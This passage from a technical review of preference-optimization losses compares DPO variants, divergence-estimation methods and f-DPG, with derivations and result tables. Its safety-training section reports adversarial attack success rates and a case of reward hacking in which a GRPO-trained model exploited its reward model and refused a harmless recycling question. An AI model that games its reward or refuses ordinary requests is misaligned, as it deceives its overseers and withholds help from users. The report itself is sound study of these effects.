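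The paper attributes the lower entropy of the f-PO losses to weaker mode coverage than the forward KL. However, the first two numerical columns and the last show that entropy falls as the optimal margin rises, apart from a near tie between α = 0.1 and EXO. This suggests another explanation, since losses with optima further from the reference model at the same β would be expected to produce less varied text, whatever their mode-seeking tendencies. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't adjust β to bring the policies to the same distance from the reference model. The predicted margins also assume that the code kept both terms of the f-PO loss.

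Results on summarization fit this explanation less well. With GPT-J as the base model and a low sampling temperature, Jensen–Shannon f-PO had slightly higher entropy than DPO (0.302 vs. 0.276). SBA had the highest entropy, at 0.318, and won 61.0% of comparisons with the preferred summaries, while f-PO won 52.5% and DPO won 47.0%.

SBA and DPO share the same optimum, so SBA's lead on dialogue must come from how pairs are weighted during training, or from chance. The win rates move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 comparisons, and the standard error would then be about 3.5 points. That makes SBA's 8.5-point lead over DPO suggestive when both are compared with the preferred responses, and its 5.5-point lead when both are compared with the reference model is weaker evidence.

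In a larger test, fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were scored on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. BPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 55.9%. The fair baseline is SimPO, which reached 53.7% on the same data, because this version of BPO used SimPO's margin. The 45.3% listed for f-PO came from an older dataset, so its gap of more than ten points from BPO is weak evidence about the losses. SimPO's margin omits the reference model, so the theorem about reaching π* doesn't cover this version of BPO, which had the best score. On Mistral-7B, adding BPO to ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%.

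### Soft labels from a preference model

A different repair replaces the hard labels with estimates of p. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, first fit a reward model to the preference data. For each pair, that model supplies an estimate p̂ of the probability that the recorded winner is the better response. Their method, DP3O, then trains the policy with DPO's cross-entropy on the label

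w + (1 − w)·p̂,

where w sets the weight of the original hard label. (The paper calls this weight α, but it has no connection with the alpha-divergence.) Setting w = 1 gives back DPO.

The correction varies from pair to pair, unlike the constant ε in label smoothing. If p̂ is 0.6 and w is zero, training raises the margin only until σ(m) reaches 0.6, and lowers it if σ(m) is already higher. With unlimited data, DP3O's optimum is σ(m) = w·p + (1 − w)·p̂, where p and p̂ now refer to the same response. The policy is therefore calibrated only if the reward model is.

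DPO already has the right optimum, so with a forward-KL loss, soft labels can help only because data is limited. Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss with true probabilities varies less between datasets than one with hard labels. When the probabilities are estimated, their error bound has an extra term for the reward model's errors, and soft labels help only if the reduction in variance outweighs those errors. Soft labels would help more with the other divergences, because with p̂ as the label, the α-PO, Jensen–Shannon and EXO losses would all have their minimum at σ(m) = p̂. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

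Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model can provide a useful training signal for a policy that learns from the same pairs because the reward model is harder to overfit. It adds a single linear layer that turns the network's final state into one number, whereas DPO builds its reward from log ratios over a whole vocabulary at every token. When they flipped labels at random in one test, the DPO-style model memorized the random labels completely, while the reward model with the same backbone stayed at chance.

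They also report that the reward model's probabilities were closer to the truth than DPO's. Their formula for DPO's probability in that comparison omits β, although the formula in the algorithm includes it. If the evaluation code also omitted β, a value below 1 would make DPO look more overconfident than it was.

The controlled experiments used a known "gold" reward model both to label pairs according to the Bradley–Terry model and to judge the results. The policies were Pythia-2.8B models. The table averages each method's win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses, with the original labels and with 30% or 45% of them flipped. In each of three rounds, iterative DPO generates new responses and labels them with a learned reward model.

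| Method | No flips (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 45% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DPO with constant smoothing (cDPO) | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Constant smoothing made DPO worse or left it about the same at every noise level. The smoothing pulls σ(m) toward one half on every pair, including pairs that annotators agree on. DP3O's lead over DPO was largest with 30% of labels flipped. With 45% flipped, little signal remained for any method, and iterative DPO amplified its reward model's errors.

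Without extra noise, DP3O scored nearly five points below iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO. Soft labels from a DPO policy gave worse results than those from the reward model, which supports their claim that the quality of p̂ matters as well as its softness.

Gains on public benchmarks were smaller. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. In an additional test, DP3O predicted preferences more accurately than DPO. But accuracy depends only on whether σ(m) is above or below one half, so it is indirect evidence about calibration.

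### Matching the scale of the reward

Cal-DPO also promises calibration, but in another sense of the word. Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated when log(π_θ/π_ref) equals r/β for each individual response. Their concern is the decline in winners' likelihoods during DPO training, which NCA also addresses. Cal-DPO adds two squared errors to a DPO-style loss:

(log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − 1/(2β))² + (log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + 1/(2β))².

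These terms pull the winner's log ratio toward a fixed positive value and the loser's toward the negative of that value. This amounts to assuming a reward of ½ for every winner and −½ for every loser.

That assumption does not account for how many annotators disagreed. If a fraction p prefer the first response, the squared errors alone are smallest when the difference in log ratios is (2p − 1)/β, which is linear in p, like IPO's optimum. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.7, the complete Cal-DPO loss is smallest at a difference of 3.7, while the target policy for the same β has a difference of 8.5. At the Cal-DPO minimum, σ(m) is 0.59 rather than 0.7, so Cal-DPO errs toward underconfidence, while α-PO and EXO err toward overconfidence.

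With true rewards instead of ±½, the squared errors would preserve the sizes of the reward gaps. But a policy can satisfy log(π_θ/π_ref) = r/β for every response only if the rewards make the partition function Z(x) equal to 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that Cal-DPO minimizes an upper bound on the reverse KL, but their theorem is for this version with true rewards, so it doesn't cover training on hard labels.

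Cal-DPO did prevent the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses that motivated it. During training on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, the implicit rewards of preferred responses dropped below zero under DPO but kept rising under Cal-DPO. The 7-billion-parameter starting model scored 28.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO reduced that score to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, DPO scored 10.5% and Cal-DPO 21.7%.

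Differences on human preference data were smaller. Against the preferred responses, Cal-DPO won 59.4% of comparisons on summaries and 64.6% on dialogue, compared with 57.6% and 59.4% for DPO. None of these experiments measured whether σ(m) matched the frequency of annotators' choices, so they are evidence for the separate benefit of controlling individual log ratios.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

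So far we have assumed that p = σ(r₁ − r₂). If some other function links rewards to choices, a policy that predicts preferences well may still imply the wrong rewards. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that p = Φ(r₁ − r₂) for some unknown increasing function Φ.

One of his test functions is

Φ(u) = ½·σ(4(u − 1.5)) + ½·σ(4(u + 1.5)).

Annotators could fall into two equal groups with opposite leanings, so that small reward gaps seldom change anyone's choice. The better response then wins 56% of comparisons when the reward gap is 1 and 94% when it is 2. DPO would convert these win rates to reward gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, making the second gap more than eleven times the first instead of twice as large. The converted gaps would also be inconsistent across pairs, since two gaps of 1 would add up to 0.48 rather than 2.76, so no policy could be calibrated on every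 pair.

If Φ is unknown, preference labels don't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and stretching Φ to match would leave the labels unchanged. A fixed β therefore has no clear meaning. Kallus instead caps the KL divergence from the reference model and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under that cap. That policy has the reward-tilted form for some β, and finding it requires only the relative sizes of the reward gaps.

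He proposes three ways to learn them:

- **PSPO** alternates between two steps. It fits an increasing curve that converts the policy's margins into win probabilities, then improves the policy with that curve held fixed.
- **OSPO** estimates the win probability at each margin with a smooth regression and puts the estimate into the likelihood. Small errors in the regression have only a second-order effect on the policy.
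- **RSPO** compares one preference pair with another and avoids estimating Φ. Its practical version applies the logistic loss to the sum of two pairs' margins, which keeps some dependence on the Bradley–Terry form.

After training, Kallus tempers the policy, as in f-PO, but chooses the exponent c in π_ref^(1−c)·π_θ^c so that the average KL divergence on a sample of prompts equals the budget. For a language model, Kallus approximates this by mixing the reference and trained models' next-token scores.

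Rescaling would also remove much of the confound between α and β. Without smoothing, the optimal α-PO policy is the target for αβ, and rescaling with c = α turns it into exactly the target for β. Rescaling can't fully correct EXO, because EXO's optimal margins are not proportional to the reward gaps, but it would still allow a comparison of the two losses at equal distance from the reference model.

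Kallus's simulations used ten possible actions, 1,000 preference pairs and 1,000 repetitions, with a KL budget of 0.2. All methods did well when the Bradley–Terry model was correct. As Φ moved away from that model, the rewards of DPO and RSPO fell. PSPO was less effective overall but barely affected by the change. OSPO had the highest reward throughout.

A test on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, used synthetic preferences on 5,000 prompts, with four repetitions. DPO again deteriorated as the Bradley–Terry model became less accurate, while the three alternatives deteriorated less. This time OSPO and PSPO were noisy, and RSPO was the most stable of the three. Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively. He generated the preferences from a known reward and a chosen Φ, so the results show that a wrong link function can harm DPO, but not how far real annotators depart from the Bradley–Terry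 model.

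## What do methods built on the variational bound itself estimate?

All the losses so far approximate a divergence between the policy and the target π*, and training makes it smaller. Another group of methods uses a divergence between the preferred responses and the rejected ones. Training raises the estimate of that divergence, and π* doesn't appear in it. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, set out this view and used it to reinterpret several existing losses. It starts from a standard way of estimating an f-divergence from samples. (Before the experiments, calculations that name no source are this report's own.)

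### A lower bound from any function

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same outcomes, and let f be a generator. The convex conjugate of f is

f*(t) = sup_u [t·u − f(u)],

the largest amount by which a line of slope t through the origin exceeds f. It follows that f(u) ≥ t·u − f*(t) for every u and t. Now choose any function T of the outcome v, set u = P(v)/Q(v) and t = T(v), and average both sides over Q. The left side becomes the divergence. On the right, the ratio P/Q turns the first average into one over P:

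D_f(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)].

So any T for which these averages are finite gives a lower bound. The bound is tight when each t is the slope of f at the corresponding u, that is, when T = f′(P/Q), so the divergence is the supremum of the right side over T. Researchers call T the critic. We can estimate the right side from samples of P and Q alone, without knowing their probabilities.

For KL(P‖Q), the generator is u log u and its conjugate is e^(t−1). Birrell, Katsoulakis and Pantazis (2020), in *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation*, show how to improve this bound by subtracting a constant ν from T. The right side becomes E_P[T] − ν − e^(−ν−1)·E_Q[e^T], which is largest at ν = log E_Q[e^T] − 1. Substituting that value gives the Donsker–Varadhan form:

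KL(P‖Q) = sup_T {E_P[T] − log E_Q[e^T]}.

For any given T, this bound is at least as high as the first one. Adding a constant to T doesn't change the bound, so it is tight when T equals log(P/Q) plus any constant. In numerical tests, Birrell and colleagues found that improved bounds of this kind converged several times faster than the originals.

### KTO, BCO and KLDO

Haldar and colleagues take P to be the distribution of preferred responses and Q that of rejected ones, each together with its prompt. The critic is a function of the policy's implicit reward, r_θ = β·log(π_θ/π_ref). This setup describes KTO and BCO (binary classifier optimization), which other researchers proposed in 2024. Both train on single responses labeled good or bad, so they don't need pairs. Haldar and colleagues add their own method, KLDO (KL-divergence optimizer).

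| Method | Divergence between P and Q | Function of the implicit reward | Lowest loss, according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Total variation | σ(r_θ − z₀) − ½ | 1 − TV |
| BCO | Jensen–Shannon | σ(r_θ − δ) | log 4 − 2·JS |
| KLDO | KL | r_θ | −KL |

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. The offset z₀ is β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref), and δ is midway between the average implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

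The KLDO loss is the Donsker–Varadhan bound with its sign reversed:

−E_P[r_θ] + log E_Q[e^(r_θ)].

KLDO's gradient raises r_θ for all preferred responses with equal weight. It lowers r_θ for each rejected response in proportion to e^(r_θ), so the rejected responses with the highest r_θ fall most. This weight is divided by the average of e^(r_θ) over all rejected responses. A small batch would estimate that average badly and bias the gradient, so KLDO keeps a moving average across batches.

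The same recipe works for any generator. The f-divergence optimizer (FDO) minimizes

−E_P[g(r_θ)] + E_Q[f*(g(r_θ))],

where g is an increasing function, called the link, that keeps the critic within the range where f* is finite.

The dataset fixes P and Q, so training changes the critic but not the divergence between them. An untrained policy has r_θ = 0 everywhere, which gives a KLDO estimate of zero, and training raises the estimate toward that divergence. The loss does not measure the policy's distance from π*, and maximizing the estimate need not produce π*.

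### The policy that makes the KL bound tight

Suppose that π_ref generates two responses independently and annotators choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. Let w(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from the reference model:

w(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(y′))], with y′ drawn from π_ref.

Since y can be either of the two responses, P(y) = 2·π_ref(y)·w(y) and Q(y) = 2·π_ref(y)·(1 − w(y)). Their ratio is w/(1 − w), the odds of beating a random reference response. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is tight when r_θ equals the logarithm of those odds plus a constant, which gives the policy

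π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·[w(y)/(1 − w(y))]^(1/β).

For the three-response example with β = 1, the result is close to π*:

| Response | Reward | w | Odds | KLDO policy | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.76 | 3.16 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The divergence between preferred and rejected responses is 0.233 here. If the policy were already π*, the KLDO estimate would be 0.228, so further training would move the policy slightly away from π*.

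KLDO doesn't reach π* because averaging over opponents compresses the differences in reward. As a response's reward rises, its log odds rise at the rate 1 − Var[σ(r − r′)]/(w(1 − w)), which never exceeds 1. The compression is mild in the example, where each reward gap of 1 becomes a gap of about 0.87. It is much stronger if the third reward is 6 instead of 2. Response 3 makes up a fifth of the reference model's output, so a fifth of its opponents are copies of itself, and its odds can't exceed 9 to 1. KLDO then gives it 75% of the probability, compared with 98% under π*. The same limit applies when many different responses share the top reward.

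This derivation is exact for a single prompt. With many prompts, KLDO takes one logarithm over all of them, which absorbs only one constant, but each prompt's policy has its own partition function.

### When no policy can make the bound tight

The proofs by Haldar and colleagues treat r_θ as an arbitrary function. But a policy's probabilities sum to one, so its implicit rewards must satisfy E_{π_ref}[e^(r_θ/β)] = 1. This constraint doesn't matter for KLDO on a single prompt, because adding a constant to r_θ doesn't change its bound. BCO's δ is close to the right constant, differing from it by 0.014 in the example.

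KTO does worse. Its ideal critic is +½ for responses that are more common among the winners and −½ for all others. The theorem's optimal policy therefore drops response 1 and keeps the other two in the reference model's proportions, (0, 0.6, 0.4). However, r_θ − z₀ always averages zero under the policy, so σ(r_θ − z₀) can't be close to 1 for all the responses the policy gives. The total variation in the example is 0.29, but with β = 1 no policy raises the KTO estimate above about 0.15.

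The FDO loss for KL, with the link g(r) = r, uses the original bound instead of the Donsker–Varadhan form. Its best policy in the example is (0.31, 0.34, 0.35), and its estimate is at most −0.27, although the divergence is 0.23. With real data the constraint is looser, because a model can raise the probability of every response in the dataset by lowering the probability of text outside it.

### DPO compares pairs with their mirror images

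According to Haldar and colleagues, DPO estimates a divergence that has no known closed form. They prove only that the minimum DPO loss is at least −2m·TV(P, Q), where m bounds the size of the implicit rewards. This inequality holds trivially because the DPO loss is never negative.

To study DPO further, they define a candidate divergence,

sup_T E[log σ(T(y₁) − T(y₂))],

with y₁ drawn from P and y₂ independently from Q. They computed it for pairs of normal distributions at increasing distances and found that it leveled off sooner than TV, Jensen–Shannon or KL. From this they predicted that DPO would be poor at separating very different distributions, such as safe and harmful responses.

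The candidate does have a closed form. The loss asks the critic to tell an ordered pair (y₁, y₂) from the same pair reversed, and the best possible result is

JS(P×Q‖Q×P) − log 2,

where P×Q means that the first response comes from P and the second from Q. Two responses provide more evidence than one. For normal distributions of equal variance, the pairs are √2 times as far apart as the single responses, which explains why the curve levels off early.

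In real preference data, the winner and the loser come from the same comparison, so they aren't independent. Let D be the distribution of pairs with the winner first, and D′ the same pairs with the loser first. DPO's lowest possible loss is log 2 − JS(D‖D′). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy that reaches it is π*, as before. In the example, JS(D‖D′) is 0.112, and the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.581.

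DPO therefore belongs in this family too, with pairs of responses as its outcomes instead of single responses. KTO, BCO and KLDO ignore which winner was paired with which loser, so they can use unpaired data. However, their optimum generally isn't π*, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data.

### Do safe and harmful prompts separate?

In safety-trained chat models, the hidden representations of safe and harmful prompts tend to form separate clusters. Haldar and colleagues propose that divergence estimation explains this. They call a method consistent if its optimal policy multiplies π_ref by a nondecreasing function of P/Q, and prove that a classifier built from such a policy's response probabilities always correctly classifies a prompt as safe or harmful. The theorem concerns output probabilities, so the evidence for the link to hidden representations is experimental.

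They trained five models on a compliance–refusal dataset. For safe prompts, the preferred response was a helpful answer and the rejected response was a stock refusal. For harmful prompts, the refusal was preferred to harmful text written by an unaligned model. The table, from the February 2025 preprint, gives the Bhattacharyya distance between the two clusters, which is larger when they overlap less. It then gives the percentage of adversarial prompts from the AdvBench benchmark that succeeded.

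| Model | Distance before training | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.10 | 2.91 / 6.2% | 3.71 / 13.3% | 6.50 / 4.7% | 5.75 / 10.8% |
| Llama 2 7B (fine-tuned) | 2.01 | 3.67 / 21.2% | 4.06 / 3.3% | 3.43 / 0.0% | 4.42 / 8.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.14 | 1.20 / 5.0% | 1.76 / 4.2% | 2.91 / 1.7% | 10.13 / 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 2.02 / 87.7% | 5.01 / 40.4% | 8.94 / 3.1% | 5.98 / 1.9% |
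| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.17 | 4.10 / 4.6% | 4.25 / 1.0% | 11.77 / 0.6% | 9.19 / 0.2% |

Separation increased in 19 of the 20 runs, and usually more with BCO and KLDO than with DPO and KTO. BCO had the lowest average attack success rate at 2.0%, compared with 4.8% for KLDO, 12.4% for KTO and 24.9% for DPO. Much of DPO's average comes from Mistral. Robustness and usefulness didn't always go together. Mistral trained with DPO was the least robust model in the table, but on ordinary instructions it won 59.8% of its comparisons with the KLDO version.

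The size of the divergence probably does not explain these differences. For a safe prompt in this dataset, the preferred responses are all answers and the rejected response is always the same refusal, so P and Q overlap little, if at all. With no overlap, total variation and Jensen–Shannon are at their maximum and KL is infinite, whatever the policy does. In that case, the differences between the methods must come from their gradients and how far training goes.

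The evidence that separation improves robustness is also weak. Haldar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.44 between cluster distance and attack success (p = 0.027), and an insignificant one of −0.13 for a second measure of clustering. Their plot uses the logarithm of the success rate. With raw percentages, the correlation across the 20 trained models in the table is −0.30, which is compatible with chance (p ≈ 0.2).

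Changing the data had a more consistent effect. They also trained Llama 3.2 1B on an ordinary preference dataset, in which the rejected response to a safe prompt was a less preferred answer instead of a refusal. Using the compliance–refusal dataset instead increased the cluster distance by 15% for DPO, 27% for KTO, 133% for BCO and 127% for KLDO. Attack success fell by 30% to 59%. This agrees with their theory, but a dataset whose preferred responses always answer safe prompts and refuse harmful ones teaches that distinction directly under any loss.

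### Building the two distributions from rewards

A math problem with a checkable answer provides a reward but no preferred or rejected responses. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the divergence estimate to this setting. It starts from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses from the current policy and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

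In f-GRPO, responses with above-average rewards form P and those with below-average rewards form Q. If μ is the average reward, the densities are proportional to

(r − μ)·e^r for r > μ, and (μ − r)·e^(−r) for r < μ.

In practice, the loss applies the FDO formula to sampled responses weighted by e^r or e^(−r), with a correction for how likely the current policy was to produce them. It also multiplies each response's term by that response's standardized reward, which brings the gradients to the same scale as in ordinary GRPO.

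P and Q never overlap here, so the divergence is always at its maximum and can't measure progress. The theory's useful result is that, with unlimited samples and a suitable link function, each round removes every response with a below-average reward from the policy. In the three-response example, the untrained policy's average reward is 0.7, so the first round leaves probabilities of (0, 0.6, 0.4). The average is then 1.4, and the second round leaves only response 3. Haldar and colleagues prove this convergence to the highest reward and present it as an advantage over GRPO, which keeps some probability on below-average responses. But the KL penalty was meant to prevent this kind of collapsed policy. The outcome is more attractive when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, because the policy then keeps all the correct answers in the reference model's proportions.

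In the mathematics tests, f-GRPO's gains over GRPO were small. After training on the LIMR dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 71.7% of GSM8K problems with GRPO and between 72.3% and 72.7% with the six versions of f-GRPO. On the harder MATH500 set, GRPO solved 60.6% and f-GRPO between 61.2% and 61.9%. Results on the competition sets AMC23 and AIME24 were mixed. Across two model sizes and three training sets, most versions had a better average rank than GRPO, but the KL version was worse in both runs trained on GSM8K.

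The safety training experiments, where no exact check exists, used a learned reward model and the compliance–refusal data. A hybrid loss, f-HAL, averages the FDO loss on preference data with the f-GRPO loss on the policy's own samples. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with ranges covering six divergences. The first attack adds automatically optimized text (GCG) to AdvBench requests, and the second uses the SALAD benchmark. Utility is the average score on three tests of knowledge, instruction following and reasoning.

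| Method | GCG attack success (%) | SALAD attack success (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 78.9 | 47.9 |
| FDO | 0.0–22.1 | 8.8–56.5 | 47.1–48.8 |
| Hybrid f-HAL | 0.0–19.7 | 4.8–52.5 | 46.6–48.8 |
| f-GRPO | 1.5–56.3 | 17.0–87.6 | 43.3–46.1 |
| GRPO | 62.2 | 66.5 | 44.3 |

Training on the reward model alone worked badly. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. One GRPO model refused even to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Adding preference data largely fixed the problem, but FDO, which uses only preference data, did about as well as the hybrid. KL was the weakest FDO version against GCG, at 22.1%. Its missing constant could explain this, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

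### Ranked lists

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026) extends FDO from pairs to rankings of k responses. Its method, f-RPO, chooses a rank i for P with probability proportional to k − i, then a lower rank j for Q with probability proportional to j − i. With five responses, P draws from ranks one to five with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and Q with probabilities of 0%, 4%, 13%, 29% and 54%. With two responses, f-RPO reduces to FDO.

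With these weights, the optimal implicit rewards provably never reverse the true order of two responses. The policy's probabilities also follow that order if β is small enough to overcome the reference model's initial preferences. The proof assumes that a fixed utility determines every ranking, so annotators never disagree. Under that assumption, the ratio P/Q depends only on a response's percentile among the candidates. Two responses at the same percentile receive the same implicit reward even if one is slightly better than the rest and the other is vastly better, so the policy can't preserve the sizes of the reward gaps as π* does.

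In the experiments, five models answered each prompt and a reward model ranked the answers. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings in which neighboring scores were clearly separated, which brings the data closer to the no-disagreement assumption. They measured the rank correlation between the trained model's length-normalized likelihoods and the reward model's order. The figures are for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over five runs. KL means KL(P‖Q), with the preferred responses first, and reverse KL means KL(Q‖P). PL-DPO extends DPO to rankings.

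| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 |
| PL-DPO | 0.113 |
| f-RPO, Pearson χ² | 0.105 |
| f-RPO, Jensen–Shannon | 0.104 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 |
| f-RPO, squared Hellinger | 0.094 |
| f-RPO, KL | 0.093 |
| Untrained model | 0.031 |

Only two of the six f-RPO versions beat PL-DPO, so the divergence view alone doesn't account for the improvement. The rest of the paper mainly uses those two. The total-variation version won 81.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while PL-DPO won 56.5%. On Llama 8B the lead was smaller, at 55.3% to 48.6%.

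## Which divergence has worked best in experiments?

Given a flexible enough model and unlimited data, all the divergences between the policy and the target π* would produce the same policy. Only experiments can show which one works best under ordinary conditions. Go and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2023, training on text that the policy itself generated, and found that the Jensen–Shannon divergence was the best all-round choice. Han and colleagues later compared six divergences on preference pairs and got their best results from the alpha-divergence with α = 0.1. (As before, calculations that name no source are this report's own.)

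### Turning a divergence into a reward

The method of Go and colleagues, f-DPG, needs a target whose relative probabilities a program can compute, but it never samples from that target. It draws responses from the current policy and follows the gradient

∇D_f(π_θ‖π*) = E[f′(π_θ/π*)·∇log π_θ],

where the expectation runs over those responses. An ordinary policy gradient has the same form, with a reward where this one has −f′(π_θ/π*), so Go and colleagues call that quantity a pseudo-reward. It is high for responses that the policy gives less often than the target does and low for responses that it gives too often. The partition function inside π* equals the average of π_ref·exp(r/β)/π_θ over the policy's samples, and f-DPG keeps a running estimate of it.

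The next table shows the pseudo-reward for a response that is 1/100, 1, or 100 times as likely under the target as under the policy. A constant added to each row makes its middle value zero without changing the expected gradient. The alpha row follows from a gradient formula in *APO* (2025), a later method based on the alpha-divergence.

| Divergence | π*/π_θ = 0.01 | π*/π_θ = 1 | π*/π_θ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
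| Forward KL | −0.99 | 0 | 99 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | −1.8 | 0 | 18 |
| Reverse KL | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.68 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The forward KL gives very large rewards to rare samples. One task was to write text containing the word "Wikileaks", which appears in about eight of every million texts from the original model. In one version, the target keeps only texts with the word. Before training, the forward-KL pseudo-reward is 125,000 for a text that contains the word and zero for any other text. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-rewards are 11.0 and −0.7. Both gradient estimates are correct on average, but the forward-KL estimate is far noisier.

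The reverse KL has the opposite problem. Its pseudo-reward falls without limit for responses that the target almost never gives, so the policy learns to avoid them and may stop giving good responses too. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward never falls below −log 2, and it grows only logarithmically for responses that the target gives much more often than the policy does.

### Which divergence won on which task

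Go and colleagues tested four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Some tasks used the reward-tilted target, some used a target that keeps only texts meeting a condition, and others used one that requires a certain average, such as equal numbers of biographies of women and men. They could not use the reverse KL for targets that keep only texts meeting a condition, because it is infinite when the target rules out texts that the policy can produce.

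| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | GPT-2 | Reverse KL had the highest reward and the least variety; Jensen–Shannon did best over the four divergences together |
| Including a given word | GPT-2 | Forward KL was worst, even measured by forward KL |
| Gender balance in biographies of scientists | GPT-2 trained on biographies | Reverse KL was best, with lower entropy; forward KL was worst |
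| Equal regard for Christians and Muslims | GPT-2 | Total variation converged poorly |
| Factually consistent summaries | T5-small | Jensen–Shannon beat forward KL |
| Python functions that compile | GPT-Neo 125M | Jensen–Shannon beat forward KL |

Total variation did badly on the regard task because the original model was already close to the target. Total variation's pseudo-reward is always ½ or −½, however small the mismatch, so the gradient stays noisy near the solution. Across the versions of f-DPG, the ratio of the two groups' regard scores still improved on average, from 1:0.68 to 1:0.80.

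The sentiment task is the closest to preference optimization. Its reward is log φ, where φ is a classifier's probability that a text is positive. This is the Bradley–Terry reward for someone who chooses between two texts with probabilities proportional to φ. With β = 0.1, the target multiplies the original model's probabilities by φ¹⁰, so a text with φ = 0.5 is weighted about a thousandth as much as one with φ = 1.

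Minimizing the reverse KL on this task is the same as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. This method reached the lowest reverse KL by far but did not reduce the other three divergences. Minimizing the forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence reduced all four. The table lists measures of the generated text, followed by, for the word tasks, the share of texts that contained the required word. Self-BLEU measures how much different samples overlap, so a higher value means less variety. Lower perplexity, measured by a separate model, means more fluent text.

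| Divergence | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity | Texts with the required word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 | 45% |
| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 | 60% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 | 66% |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 | 60% |

The reverse KL produced more fluent but more repetitive text on the sentiment task, as expected from a policy that covers only part of its target. Self-BLEU is better evidence of the repetition than entropy, because its standard deviation is only 0.01, compared with 8 to 10 for entropy. On the word tasks, the four versions had nearly the same Self-BLEU, so a mode-seeking loss doesn't always produce visibly less varied text.

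A higher share of texts with the required word isn't always better, either. If all these runs used the reward-tilted target with β = 0.1, that target would include the word in about 65% of texts, averaged over the four words Go and colleagues used. Jensen–Shannon's 66% would then almost match the target.

One or a few versions usually did best on all the divergences, although Go and colleagues had expected each version to do best on the divergence it minimized. They summarize the results as a trade-off between diversity and alignment, meaning how well the text satisfies the preference. Forward KL gave low alignment and high diversity, while reverse KL gave high alignment and low diversity. In every experiment they plotted, no other version beat Jensen–Shannon on both measures. On the sentiment task, the ranking of the divergences stayed the same as they increased the model size to 1.5 billion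 parameters.

### Why the f-DPG results may not apply to DPO

One control experiment by Go and colleagues shows that limited model capacity does not explain the forward KL's poor results. They took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on movie reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. Because the two models have the same architecture, the policy could represent the target exactly. The forward-KL version still progressed slowly, and its total variation distance from the target increased. The reverse-KL version lost entropy at first but then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution.

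Tuning doesn't explain why the forward KL did worse than the other divergences, since Go and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for the forward-KL version and reused them for the others. Larger batches reduced its noise, but it still did worse. The likely cause is the size of its pseudo-rewards.

Preference pairs do not have this problem. DPO weights each pair by 1 − σ(m), which never exceeds 1, however much the policy underrates the winner. The f-DPG experiments are therefore weak evidence against DPO, even though DPO also corresponds to the forward KL. The trade-off between alignment and diversity may carry over better to preference pairs, because it depends on which errors a divergence penalizes and not only on gradient noise. But with two responses per prompt, the pairwise losses only loosely approximate their divergences.

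### f-PO on summaries and dialogue

Han and colleagues first tested f-PO with Pythia-2.8B on the same summarization and dialogue tasks that Ji and colleagues used for EXO. They trained for one epoch with a learning rate of 1e-6 and a batch size of 64.

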